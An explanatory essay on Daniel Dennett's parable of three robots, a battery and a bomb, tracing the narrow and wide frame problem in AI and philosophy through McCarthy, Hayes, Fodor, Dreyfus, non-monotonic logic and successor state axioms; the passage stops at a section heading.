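# Dennett's Robots and the Bomb on the Wagon: A Parable of the Frame Problem

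## What happens to the three robots, and what is the frame problem?

The frame problem, in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, is the problem of how a reasoning system can keep track of what its actions change and what they leave alone. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed it in 1969 as a technical problem about describing actions in formal logic. Philosophers later used the same name for the broader question of how an agent that knows a great deal, and has little time, finds the knowledge relevant to what it is about to do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this broader question in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots, a battery and a bomb.

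### The story

The first robot, R1, has only to fend for itself. Its designers arrange for it to learn that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans an action it calls PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t), which means pulling the wagon out of the room at time t, and correctly predicts that this will bring the battery out. R1 gets the battery out before the explosion, but the bomb is also on the wagon and comes out with it.

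In Dennett's telling, R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon but did not realise that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along. The designers conclude that their next robot must recognise the side effects of its acts as well as the intended results, and that it should deduce them from the descriptions it already uses to plan.

The designers call the new model R1D1, the "robot-deducer", and put it in much the same predicament. It too hits on PULLOUT and begins to work through the implications, as intended. It has just deduced that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, which has no bearing on the battery. The bomb explodes as the robot is starting to prove another irrelevant result, that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

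The designers next decide that a robot must tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and ignore the latter. They develop a method of tagging each implication as relevant or irrelevant and install it in R2D1, the "robot-relevant-deducer". To their surprise, R2D1 sits outside the room while the bomb ticks. When they yell at it to do something, it answers that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications" and putting each irrelevant one it finds on a list of those it must ignore. It is still doing this when the bomb goes off.

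Dennett writes that all three robots suffer from the frame problem, and that anyone who wants to build a robot as quick and perceptive as R2D2 from the *Star Wars* films will have to solve it. He describes no fourth robot that succeeds, and he offers no solution or original suggestion about where to look for one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the first significant mention of the problem in philosophy to Dennett's 1978 book *Brainstorms*, where he asked how a creature with many beliefs about the world could keep them roughly accurate when it acts. The robot essay existed in draft by 1982, the date McCarthy (1985) gives it in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*. Cambridge University Press published it in 1984 in *Minds, Machines, and Evolution*, edited by Christopher Hookway, and Zenon Pylyshyn reprinted it in his 1987 volume *The Robot's Dilemma*,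 according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Daniel C. Dennett*. Pylyshyn's volume also included papers by several people who disagreed with Dennett about what the frame problem is. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1990) is a further reprint, in *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*.

### The narrow frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes were using the situation calculus, a way of writing logic in which formulae describe what is true in a given situation and an action leads from one situation to the next. They wanted to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it will get into a conversation. To complete the proof, they had to add the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

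The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a smaller example, with two formulae for the effects of two actions:

- Paint(x, c) results in Colour(x, c)
- Move(x, p) results in Position(x, p)

Suppose object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect A to be blue and in the garden. The second formula implies that A is in the garden, but the two formulae together don't imply that it is still blue.

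After the painting, the first formula gives Colour(A, Blue). The move then produces a new situation, and the formulae determine only A's position in it. In deductive logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every case in which the premises are true. Both formulae are true in a world where moving an object turns it green, so it does not follow that A stays blue. Nor does it follow that A is still in the house after the painting, but this is harmless here only because the move gives A a new position anyway.

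The obvious repair is to add the missing facts as further formulae. A formula saying that a given action leaves a given property unchanged is a frame axiom, and this example needs two:

- If Colour(x, c) is true before Move(x, p), it is still true afterwards
- If Position(x, p) is true before Paint(x, c), it is still true afterwards

Under the first axiom, A stays blue when it is moved. Under the second, A stays in the house when it is painted. With both axioms, all the expected conclusions follow.

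The problem is the number of frame axioms required. Two actions and two properties make four pairs, of which the effect formulae cover two and the frame axioms cover the other two. With M actions and N properties there are M×N pairs, and since most actions don't change most properties, almost every pair needs a frame axiom. A system with 100 actions and 1,000 properties has 100,000 pairs. If each action changed five properties, the effect formulae would cover 500 pairs, and the other 99,500 would need frame axioms. Every new action would add nearly a thousand more.

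A few general axioms, such as "if anything is blue, it stays blue", can't replace the whole list. Dennett points out that this one is false, and has to be false if the system is to allow for an action like painting something red. So the axioms have to be written separately for each action. An early version of Shakey, a robot built at the research institute SRI, could go through all its frame axioms only because its world was so simple that there was little to keep track of.

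McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, considered it unreasonable, and even infeasible, to write out all these axioms for a general database of common-sense knowledge. He also thought human performance showed them to be unnecessary, since people are not conscious of large numbers of facts about what stays the same and do not recite such facts when they tell someone what an action does. The point about consciousness is weak if Dennett is right, because much of *Cognitive Wheels* argues that people use a lot of banal knowledge without noticing it. The point about speech is stronger, because listeners do manage without the list, so there must be a more compact way to convey its contents or let listeners fill them in.

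The word "frame" comes from the coordinate frames of geometry. McCarthy explained that one early idea was to attach properties to a frame and state that an action changes only those listed. This reduces the number of axioms to the number of actions, but he still found it too rigid. He added that "persistence problem", which some people had begun to use, might have been a better name.

The narrow frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Ideally, a single general rule would let us assume that a property stays the same unless there is reason to think it changed. AI researchers call this rule the persistence default or the common-sense law of inertia. It has endless exceptions (someone might move the object into a pot of paint), and each exception has to cancel a conclusion the rule would otherwise support. Classical logic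 can't accommodate such a rule because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The rule therefore requires non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion.

Two other problems are closely related to the frame problem. The ramification problem is how to represent an action's indirect effects, such as the bomb moving with the wagon. In Dennett's kitchen version, a planner that assumes nothing changes except what the plan mentions will predict that moving a plate to the table leaves the turkey on it behind. The qualification problem is how to handle the endless conditions that could stop an action from having its usual effect. For example, a rowboat will get people across a river unless it leaks, the oars are missing, or a sea monster appears.

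### The wide frame problem and the dispute over the name

Dennett knowingly uses the term "frame problem" more broadly than McCarthy and Hayes, who coined it. He says they meant a narrow problem about representation, which arises only for certain ways of tackling a broader problem about planning in real time. Other people were already calling the broader problem the frame problem, and Hayes, in correspondence with Dennett, had called it "the whole pudding". Dennett apologises to both men for using the term in the broader sense. He argues that a "solution" to the narrow problem may simply push a deeper difficulty into another part of the broader one, and if so, he would rather keep the name for that elusive difficulty.

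Apart from the robots, Dennett's main illustration is a midnight snack. He goes to the fridge, makes a turkey sandwich and pours a beer. To do this, he has to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread with the knife, and that friction will keep the turkey between the slices of bread while he carries the plate. Nobody thinks about these facts while making a snack, but an agent that lacked them altogether could make the sandwich only by luck.

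A programmer who wants a machine to do the same has to decide what information to install and what form will let the machine use it. Dennett focuses mainly on the second decision. People know "trillions of things", he writes, so they cannot be storing each one as a separate sentence, and they have to be able to use what they store in the short time they have to act. He would not call a creature intelligent if it could solve any problem but needed a million years. The wide frame problem is how an agent with much knowledge and little time uses the relevant part of that knowledge when it acts.

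Dennett argues that the frame problem is more than the old problem of induction, the question of what past experience entitles anyone to expect. He supposes that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect it could detect. It gives 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon when the wagon moves. R1D1 still has to find the last figure, the one that matters, among all the others. The argument seems right as far as it goes, since a robot can have accurate beliefs and still fail to retrieve the ones it needs in time.

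According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, James Fetzer holds that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, because both are about justifying some inferences about the future over others. The encyclopedia calls this view highly controversial. The view fits the persistence default, which is an assumption that things will stay as they are, much better than it fits R1D1's search for the one useful number.

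McCarthy objected to Dennett's use of the name "frame problem", but to little else of substance. His *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* is a list of nine numbered remarks in a computer file dated 25 February 1985. The essay was in print by then, but McCarthy was evidently working from the draft, because he refers to pages 19, 25 and 26, and the published chapter runs from 129 to 152. He found the draft's definition of the frame problem unclear. He proposed keeping the term for the narrow problem and inventing a more descriptive name for the general one. He agreed with Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, that formalising non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem.

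He also made a small correction. Dennett describes frame axioms as background axioms that cover the general effects of every type of action, whereas McCarthy and Hayes had used the term only for axioms about what does not change. (Dennett's own examples are of the right kind.)

McCarthy wrote that he agreed with "almost all the rest of the paper", but he objected to Dennett's picture of an intelligent agent as a walking encyclopedia. Knowledge alone does not produce action, he argued; something has to reason from the knowledge to a decision and then act on it. He had proposed a program of that sort in 1958. In 1985 he conceded that it still did not exist and that anyone trying to build one faced "poorly understood difficulties". McCarthy therefore considered the frame problem, in his sense of the term, essentially solved, but regarded much of what worried Dennett as still open.

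McCarthy liked McDermott's name for the general problem, the "prediction problem". The name doesn't fit perfectly, since R1D1 makes no false predictions in the story. McCarthy took Dennett to be asking how to express the facts about the consequences of actions and events, but Dennett was asking at least as much how an agent finds the right facts before its time runs out.

The new name did not replace the old one, and the dispute continued. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the philosophers' versions as only superficially related to the original and reports that McDermott and Hayes both objected that the further issues had no connection with it. Dennett had borrowed the phrase from Hayes, who had by then become a critic of the way Dennett used it. Both senses are still in use, so one writer can report that the frame problem is more or less solved and another can call it a standing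 threat to computational theories of mind without either being wrong.

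## Why does each redesign fail?

### R1: a list with the bomb in two places

Dennett does not describe R1's program, but a short list of facts is enough to reproduce its mistake. Suppose R1 stores six facts and updates the list after each action. PULLOUT is defined as changing the wagon's position, so R1 updates that entry. It also updates the battery's position, because the plan was meant to move the battery and R1 checked that it would. It leaves every other entry unchanged.

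| Fact | R1's record before | R1's record after PULLOUT | The truth after PULLOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the wagon | In the room | Outside | Outside |
| Position of the battery | In the room | Outside | Outside |
| Position of the bomb | In the room | In the room | Outside |
| Battery on the wagon? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bomb on the wagon? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of the walls | White | White | White |

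Five of the six entries are correct. The wrong one puts the bomb in the room, while another entry still puts it on the wagon, which is now outside. Anyone reading the list sees the conflict at once, but R1 could connect the two entries and detect it only if it also had a rule that anything on a wagon is wherever the wagon is.

R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon but did not realise that it would come out with the wagon. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Problems, Problems* (1993), thinks the frame problem typically shows up in this way. People read a program's symbols with their own knowledge of the things named, so they credit the program with understanding the situation. Then it does something that nobody with that understanding would do.

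When R1 updates, it assumes that an action changes only what its definition says it changes. Dennett attributes this proposal to a 1971 paper by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, the designers of a planning program called STRIPS, and says it was R1's problem. His objection comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who noted that you don't do just one thing. The same mistake leaves the turkey behind in the kitchen. A programmer can patch the definition of "bring" or "plate" so that the turkey comes too, but Dennett expects each patch to create other problems. He admits that nobody can say in advance when to stop patching and look for a new approach.

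McDermott called a closely related practice the "sleeping dog" strategy. A program updates the parts of its database that represent what has changed and doesn't examine the rest. Most symbolic AI programs use some version of this strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives the example of a robot taking a tea-cup from a cupboard. The robot updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard but ignores any spoon in the cup, because its goal has nothing to do with spoons. R1 ignores the bomb in the same way. The strategy is reasonable when the worst that can happen is a lost spoon, but it gives the robot no way to tell when something it ignores is dangerous.

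R1's mistake is an example of the ramification problem, and Gryz (2013) interprets it the same way in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*. The bomb's arrival outside is a side effect that R1 failed to predict.

Adding the missing rule about things on wagons does not fully fix the error. R1 can no longer keep both entries about the bomb, but it can make the list consistent in two ways. It can record that the bomb is outside, or it can keep the entry that the bomb is in the room and record that it is no longer on the wagon. The second would be correct if the bomb had rolled off when the wagon jerked forward. Each option changes one entry and keeps the other, so a general instruction to change as little as possible doesn't determine which one R1 should choose. The designer has to add that things on wagons normally move with them, and then add similar rules for trays,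 lifts and pockets.

### R1D1: correct knowledge in no useful order

R1D1's method of deducing the consequences of its actions is more general than a fix for the wagon alone. It needs only a short proof to show that the bomb will end up outside. The bomb is on the wagon, PULLOUT takes the wagon out, and whatever is on the wagon goes with it. R1D1 never gets to this proof because its method gives it no priority over the proof that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls.

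A faster computer would not reliably help. The Conscious Entities blog post *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) points out that such a robot has to sort through an infinite set of sentences, and refers to the theorem about the wheels. If the wheels turn more than four times, they also turn more than three times, and more than two. A robot that proves whatever it can may spend any amount of time on results like these.

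Dennett uses probabilities to show that better information would not help either. He adds a fourth figure to the three already mentioned, for which way the door opens.

| What R1D1 believes | Probability | What it means for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| No live elephants will be in the room | 0.999996 | Nothing |
| The bomb will stay on the wagon | 0.997 | Destruction |
| The wheels will make an audible noise | 0.7864 | Nothing |
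| The door will open in rather than out | 0.5 | Little or nothing |

R1D1 would start with the elephants if it considered the most probable effects first, and with the door if it considered the most uncertain first. Either way, the bomb would be somewhere among the many thousands of effects in between.

Ranking the effects by expected loss, which is the probability of an effect multiplied by the harm it would do, would correctly put the bomb first, but the bomb would go off before R1D1 finished the ranking. Suppose losing the battery has a harm of 100 and noise has a harm of 0. The bomb then scores 0.997 × 100 = 99.7 and the wheels score 0.7864 × 0 = 0. To rank all the effects this way, R1D1 has to assign a harm to each one in turn, even those involving elephants.

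### R2D1: why relevance axioms make things worse

R2D1's designers want it to save time by ignoring what is irrelevant, but it has more to do than R1D1. Dennett quotes a 1981 passage in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, explains why. In a deductive system, axioms can permit inferences but not forbid them, so "each added axiom means more theorems; none can disappear."

Suppose the designers add an axiom saying that the colour of the walls is irrelevant to moving the battery. R1D1 could prove that the walls will stay white. R2D1 can prove this too, along with the fact that it is irrelevant. If it tags each of a thousand implications, it will have proved two thousand theorems. The list R2D1 is compiling when the bomb goes off consists of these tags.

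Minsky's point holds against relevance written as axioms, but not against a program whose search procedure leaves some proofs unattempted, because not trying to prove something is different from proving that it is irrelevant. Dennett seems to accept this. He writes that relevance tests may well be a good idea, though not within the deductive approach. He wants a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen part of its knowledge, without going through all of it to choose that part.

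R2D1 fails partly because its designers made it test implications for relevance only after deducing them, when it has already done the work the test was meant to save. To test an implication earlier, the robot would have to judge it before working out what it was.

### The argument about relevance

Dennett doesn't set out his argument step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

- Almost anything an agent knows may matter to what it is about to do.
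- The agent has too little time to examine everything it knows.
- An agent that sorts its knowledge into relevant and irrelevant by examining each item has examined everything.
- So an agent that acts well, and in time, must find what is relevant in some other way.

This conclusion doesn't imply that machines can't find what is relevant. People evidently do, so some way of doing it must exist.

Gryz gives two variations on the story that support the claim that almost anything may matter. If the battery were on the floor, the robot could pick it up, and the bomb on the wagon would make no difference. If the temperature outside were −100°C, which in his example would freeze the bomb, the robot could safely pull the wagon out, but no robot in the story considers the outdoor temperature. The philosopher Jerry Fodor makes a similar claim about science, where a fact from any field can bear on any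 hypothesis. Dietrich and Fields (1995) quote him in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*: "Our botany constrains our astronomy". They add that the relevance of information often becomes clear only afterwards. Otherwise, they say, we would already know what information is relevant to curing AIDS.

Dietrich and Fields also give a reason to limit the claim. Fodor holds that when people settle what to believe, they use a non-arbitrary sample of all the relevant evidence and are sensitive to everything else they believe. Dietrich and Fields argue that no computer or other physical system could meet this standard. If they are right, people don't meet it, and a robot doesn't have to. The weaker claim, that almost anything may matter in some circumstances, is compatible with a few things mattering most of the time. A robot would do well to check what else is on an object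 before moving it, even if it never considered the temperature.

Fodor calls the shortage of time "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". (Dennett has R2D1 sitting "Hamlet-like" outside the room, and credits Fodor with the allusion.) The simplest answer is a deadline. If R1D1 had to stop deducing after one minute and act on what it had found, it would know that the walls will keep their colour, but it would still pull out the wagon with the bomb on it. A deadline helps only if the robot has considered the important things by then, so Hamlet's problem is partly about what to think of first.

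Dennett has a better reply to the point about time. Even intelligent people overlook flaws in their plans that seem obvious later. He suggests that they seldom paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did and check their progress as they go. An agent that checks its progress doesn't have to foresee every effect before it starts. R1, for example, could have looked back at the wagon in the doorway and seen the bomb.

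Dennett answers that the agent must still recall the right story at the right time and recognise trouble when it appears. That is a smaller task than predicting everything, but of the same kind. McDermott also appealed to human error, and Fodor replied that people's limitations don't explain how a mind limits what it considers. The bomb makes the parable unusually harsh on mistakes, since most mistakes in moving a wagon leave time to try again.

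The "other way" in the conclusion might work like a search engine. When someone types a query, the engine looks the words up in an index instead of reading the whole web. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "banana" and "mandolin": an engine can find every page that mentions both, among several billion, in a fraction of a second. According to the blog Conscious Entities, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars similarly asked whether, if the trouble is just the number of propositions, there aren't better ways to find the right one than searching them in order. The blog replies that the set is infinite. That is true of what R1D1 could deduce but not of what it has stored, and an index only has to cover what is stored.

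The encyclopedia's stronger reply is that something has to choose the keywords. A reasoner may be able to retrieve everything it knows about bananas and mandolins, but the puzzle is how it works out that it should look those up.

This reply is fair in general but weak against the parable. R1 already has its keyword, because its plan is to pull the wagon. Looking up "wagon" would return the wheels, the battery and the bomb, and a robot that always checked what was on the things it moved would have avoided R1's mistake. The bomb is on an object named in the plan, whereas the outdoor temperature in Gryz's example is much less closely related to the plan, and nothing in PULLOUT would prompt a robot to look it up. Dennett's conclusion therefore depends on harder cases than the one in his story.

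Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that rules cannot tell a robot what is relevant. Relevance depends on context, so a robot following rules must first recognise the context. To do that, it must pick out the features that matter, which depend on a broader context still. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". His example, quoted in Salay's *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, is a program that stores its knowledge in packets for stereotyped situations such as birthday parties. To see why an exchange of gifts matters, the program must select the birthday packet from perhaps millions, and it needs another packet to tell it which one to select.

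Salay separates Dreyfus's regress from the claim that anything may matter. Because anything may matter, nobody can write a complete list of what an action might affect. The regress would arise even with a complete list, since the robot would still have to decide which entries applied to its situation.

A regress is fatal only if it never stops, and a researcher may hope that this one ends in a context the robot doesn't have to infer. R1 seems to have such a context, because its designers gave it a single job and let it know about the bomb. A fixed context like this is less useful to a robot that moves between kitchens, hospitals and birthday parties. Critics of classical AI made a similar complaint about its successes, which came in narrow domains such as chess, where the designers knew in advance which facts could be relevant.

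### Is the problem new?

Dennett calls the frame problem "a new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers failed to notice. To explain how they missed it, he tells a story about two children who take cookies without asking. One gets away with it, but the other gets a spanking each time she tries, and she stops. A follower of David Hume would say that she comes to link the idea of reaching for a cookie to the idea of spanking, and that idea to pain, so of course she refrains.

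Dennett asks why the idea of pain should make her refrain, when it might have made her pirouette or recite poetry. Refraining is the only response that makes sense given what pain means. But this answer assumes that some mechanism gives ideas the effects that fit their meanings, and Dennett thinks philosophers left that mechanism for someone else to explain. AI researchers had to face the question because a computer starts with no knowledge of the world.

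The story is good evidence that AI exposed a neglected question, but not that the question is separate from induction. To show that it is separate, Dennett relies on R1D1, which fails even though all its probabilities are correct. An argument of Fodor's gives some support to Fetzer's contrary view that the frame problem is a case of induction. Fodor defines a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off then changes every particle in the universe, so the assumption that most things stay the same holds only if we choose suitable properties.

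Nelson Goodman had raised a parallel difficulty for induction with "grue", a property that applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the evidence alone which property to project into the future. Gryz replies that Fodor's point can be made without odd properties. The positions of elementary particles change constantly, and people ignore them because they are irrelevant to almost anything people do. If so, Fodor's puzzle is about relevance after all, and the parallel with Goodman gives Fetzer little support in the case of R1D1.

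The disagreement depends largely on how much "induction" covers. In the narrow sense, the problem of induction is what to believe about the future given certain evidence, and Dennett's R1D1 has solved it but still loses its battery. In the broader sense, which Fodor uses, the problem includes finding the evidence that bears on a question, and R1D1 has not solved it. As Dietrich and Fields explain, Fodor treats settling on a belief as equivalent to confirming a scientific hypothesis, and both involve deciding what information is relevant. Hayes rejected Fetzer's view in 1991. Harnad reports that Hayes and his co-author Kenneth Ford regarded many of the problems grouped under the name "frame problem", including inference, perception and updating, as distinct.

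In Pylyshyn's *The Robot's Dilemma* (1987), where every chapter devotes considerable attention to defining the frame problem, Hayes had already complained about the philosophers' use of the term: "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". In his chapter, subtitled "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem", McDermott describes a widespread belief that there is a special problem of getting machines to make all the useful inferences in a situation and none of the useless ones. He notes that people often call this the frame problem.

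Dietrich and Fields draw a distinction that makes the protests easier to understand. Viewed from outside the machine, the frame problem is the designer's. Hayes defined it this way in 1973, as the problem of finding adequate "laws of motion", meaning rules for how the world changes from one situation to the next. Dennett and Fodor were writing about the problem viewed from inside, where the robot has to revise its beliefs correctly and efficiently as it acts.

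A designer could complete the laws of motion for the wagon and still build R1D1. Hayes and McDermott were therefore right that the philosophers had changed the subject, but the robot's problem is still real. Dietrich and Fields think the designer's problem would not arise without the robot's problem.

The philosopher of science Clark Glymour, who wrote a commentary on Dennett's essay for the same volume, later returned to the frame problem in *Android Epistemology for Babies*. Drawing on psychological work on causation, he suggests that principles of causal inference may help with it. The idea has some appeal here, because a robot with a causal model would represent the bomb's position as depending on the wagon's, and the colour of the walls as independent of both. It could trace the effects of PULLOUT from the wagon without considering the walls. But it would also find that the wheels turn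 and make noise, and it would still need some way to know that the bomb was the effect to worry about.

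## Has the frame problem been solved?

AI researchers have largely solved the narrow frame problem, but a robot equipped with their solution could still lose its battery. Murray Shanahan calls the narrow problem "more-or-less solved" in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He is not a neutral judge, since he also wrote a 1997 book called *Solving the Frame Problem*, but the solutions are simple enough to check against the wagon example.

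### Non-monotonic reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

Around 1980, several researchers devised logics in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. Roughly, a program using it assumes that as few things are abnormal as its premises allow. Given a premise about a rowboat, it assumes the boat has oars, and it drops that assumption if another premise says the oars are missing. To apply circumscription to the frame problem, the designer counts every change as an abnormality. The program then accepts the course of events with the fewest changes. This expresses the persistence default in logic.

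Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, pointed out that hardly anyone had checked whether these logics gave the expected results on practical problems. Their counterexample, the Yale shooting problem, begins with Fred alive. Someone then loads a gun, waits, and fires it at him. The program's two persistence defaults are that living things stay alive and that loaded guns stay loaded.

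| | What people expect | The rival story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| After firing | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Default broken | Living things stay alive | Loaded guns stay loaded |

Each story breaks one default, so a program that looks for the fewest changes can't choose between them. R1's list had the same problem, because either way of making it consistent changed one entry. McDermott was partly criticising his own work, since he and Jon Doyle had developed one of these logics in 1980.

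Lormand describes two ways to break the tie. Some researchers enforce the earlier default first, because the wait comes before the shot. This gives the right answer about Fred but the wrong answer in other cases. If a car disappears from a car park overnight, a program that puts off every change as long as possible will conclude that it disappeared just before the owner came back. Others prefer the expected story because the shot is a reason to conclude that Fred died, and there is no reason to conclude that the gun became unloaded. This seems closer to how people think about it, but the designer then has to define in logic what counts as a reason.

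### One axiom for each property

In 1991 the logician Ray Reiter showed how to manage without non-monotonic reasoning in many cases. In his method, the designer writes one successor state axiom for each property. It gives the exact conditions under which the property holds after any action: either the action makes it true, or it was true already and the action doesn't make it false. For the property of being in the room, a simple version is:

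- InRoom(x, do(a, s)) ↔ InRoom(x, s) ∧ a ≠ PullOut(x) ∧ ¬∃w [a = PullOut(w) ∧ On(x, w, s)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. In words, a thing is in the room after an action if and only if it was there before and the action did not pull it out, or pull out a wagon it was on. (Actions that bring things into the room would need another clause.)

Suppose the action is PullOut(Wagon). The bomb and the battery were in the room, but they were on the wagon, so they are no longer in the room. A chair on the floor was also in the room, but the action doesn't pull it out and it isn't on the wagon, so it is still there. The designer never has to write that pulling out a wagon doesn't move chairs.

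The method also handles the Fred example. Under the axiom for "loaded", a loaded gun stays loaded unless someone unloads or fires it. Waiting involves neither, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and Fred dies. The rival story, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, contradicts the axiom, so the two stories no longer tie.

The earlier system of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needed 99,500 frame axioms. It now needs 1,000 successor state axioms, plus 100 axioms that state when each action is possible. Adding an action that changes five properties now means editing five axioms and writing one new one, instead of writing nearly a thousand.

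Lormand objects that the method replaces a huge number of axioms with "implausibly bold" ones. The designer has to assume, for example, that the system knows every possible cause of a given kind of effect. Under the wagon axiom, nothing can leave the room unless someone pulls it out, so it is logically impossible for a thief to carry off the battery. A designer who later thinks of thieves has to rewrite the axiom, because in classical logic a new premise can't withdraw an existing one.

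The designer must also still account for indirect effects. If the bomb is on a crate and the crate is on the wagon, the axiom as written implies that the bomb stays in the room when the robot pulls the wagon out, because the bomb is not directly on the wagon. The designer can fix this by defining "on" to cover stacked objects, but has to anticipate the problem first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists indirect effects among the things a full solution must handle, along with simultaneous actions, actions with uncertain results, and continuous change.

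Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational side of the frame problem, which is how to write the facts down, from the inferential side, which is how to work out the new situation without a separate calculation for everything that stays the same. Successor state axioms solve only the representational side. This matters for R1D1 because a robot that needed a full description of the world after PULLOUT would have to apply all 1,000 axioms, most of which would only confirm that something had not changed. Thielscher's alternative uses axioms that update the description of the state.

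Even a perfect set of axioms wouldn't have saved R1. With the axiom for being in the room, R1 could have worked out where the bomb would be, but it only checked the battery, and nothing in the axiom would have led it to check anything else. R1D1, with the same axiom, would check everything. The designers could avoid both problems by changing the goal to "the battery is somewhere the bomb isn't", so that the robot would have to check where any plan left the bomb. They could do so only because they already knew that the bomb mattered.

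### Stopping early

Perhaps the robot doesn't need to find everything relevant. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people have bounded rationality, which means they settle for an option that is good enough and use shortcuts to limit what they consider. A robot could do the same and accept that the bomb will sometimes go off. Fodor's reply to the appeal to human error applies here too, since it is still unclear where the robot should set the limit on what it considers.

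Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, poses a dilemma for the reply. If the robot has to judge when a shortcut is appropriate, it needs to know what is relevant to that judgement, and the problem comes back. If it uses the shortcut everywhere, there is no reason to expect that what it ignores will be irrelevant. One shortcut he lists is to ignore features that competing options share, which is usually sensible because a shared feature can't help anyone choose. But if R1 were deciding whether to push or pull the wagon out, the bomb would come along either way, so the shortcut would make R1 ignore it.

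Wheeler's dilemma is a strong objection to shortcuts that a designer picks in advance, but a weaker one to limits that a robot learns from experience. A robot that had lost several batteries might learn to look at what is on a wagon before moving it, without working out why this is relevant. Its history would then explain where the limit lies. The robot would still be badly prepared for a danger unlike any it had met, and Fodor was most concerned with such cases.

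### Using the world as its own model

R1 went wrong because its record of the room no longer matched the room. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that robots should do without such records and keep checking their sensors instead. He said his simulated robot could handle the frame problem because it never referred to an internal description that might go out of date.

This is a good answer to the problem of updating beliefs, but it helps less with planning, since a robot can't sense the results of something it hasn't done yet. A glance back from the doorway would have been soon enough for R1, but too late if the bomb had been set to go off when the wagon moved.

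Dreyfus (2007) makes a different objection in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. He calls Brooks's approach an important advance but compares the robots to ants. They respond to a small set of fixed features that their receptors can pick up, so what is relevant never changes for them. They therefore "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. Dreyfus also recalls that Brooks and Dennett set out in the 1990s to build Cog, a humanoid robot that would speak, coordinate its eyes and hands, and protect itself. He says Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had been short of graduate students and progress had only been slower than expected.

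Wheeler has more hope for this kind of robotics. Both philosophers draw on Martin Heidegger, who held that people normally encounter things as already meaningful (a hammer, for example, as something to hammer with) rather than adding meaning to bare facts. Wheeler asks what sort of machine could work like that, and finds a simple example in Barbara Webb's robot model of the female cricket.

A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. Her eardrum vibrates more on the side nearer the sound, and she moves that way. The nerve cells between her ears and her legs respond only to the rhythm of her own species' song, so other sounds don't steer her. She never has to sort relevant sounds from irrelevant ones, because the mechanism works only on the relevant one. Wheeler doesn't apply this to Dennett's robots, but one could imagine an R1 built not to move anything that ticks.

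Such a robot could avoid ticking bombs but very few other dangers, as Wheeler accepts. He divides the frame problem into acting well within one context and moving between an open-ended range of contexts. He thinks special-purpose mechanisms can handle the first part but can't explain the second, which is harder. To explain that, he turns to systems whose components constantly change one another's behaviour. His main example is GasNets, simulated neural networks in which virtual gases spread and alter the units they reach. Researchers had evolved GasNets to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler himself calls the evidence "far from decisive", and these tasks are much simpler than knowing how to behave at a birthday party.

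Neither Wheeler nor Dreyfus thinks Brooks's robots can cope with open-ended change, so they disagree less about these robots than their verdicts suggest. They mainly disagree about internal representations. Dreyfus rejects them at the basic level, because he thinks a represented fact always needs something else to make it relevant. Wheeler points to a robot that steers towards a light using a temporary map of places to avoid. The map contains only directions not to go, with no general description of the room, so the robot never has to work out what the map is relevant to. This seems a fair counterexample to Dreyfus's argument within a single task.

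Dreyfus himself thinks that experience changes how the world looks to a person. Someone who knows a city sees its streets as ways of getting somewhere, rather than consulting stored facts about them. This is a convincing description of skilled behaviour, but it doesn't tell an engineer what to build. Dreyfus looks for a mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how experience reshapes patterns of brain activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus doesn't explain how people step back and work out what is relevant in an unfamiliar case.

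### Many specialists at once

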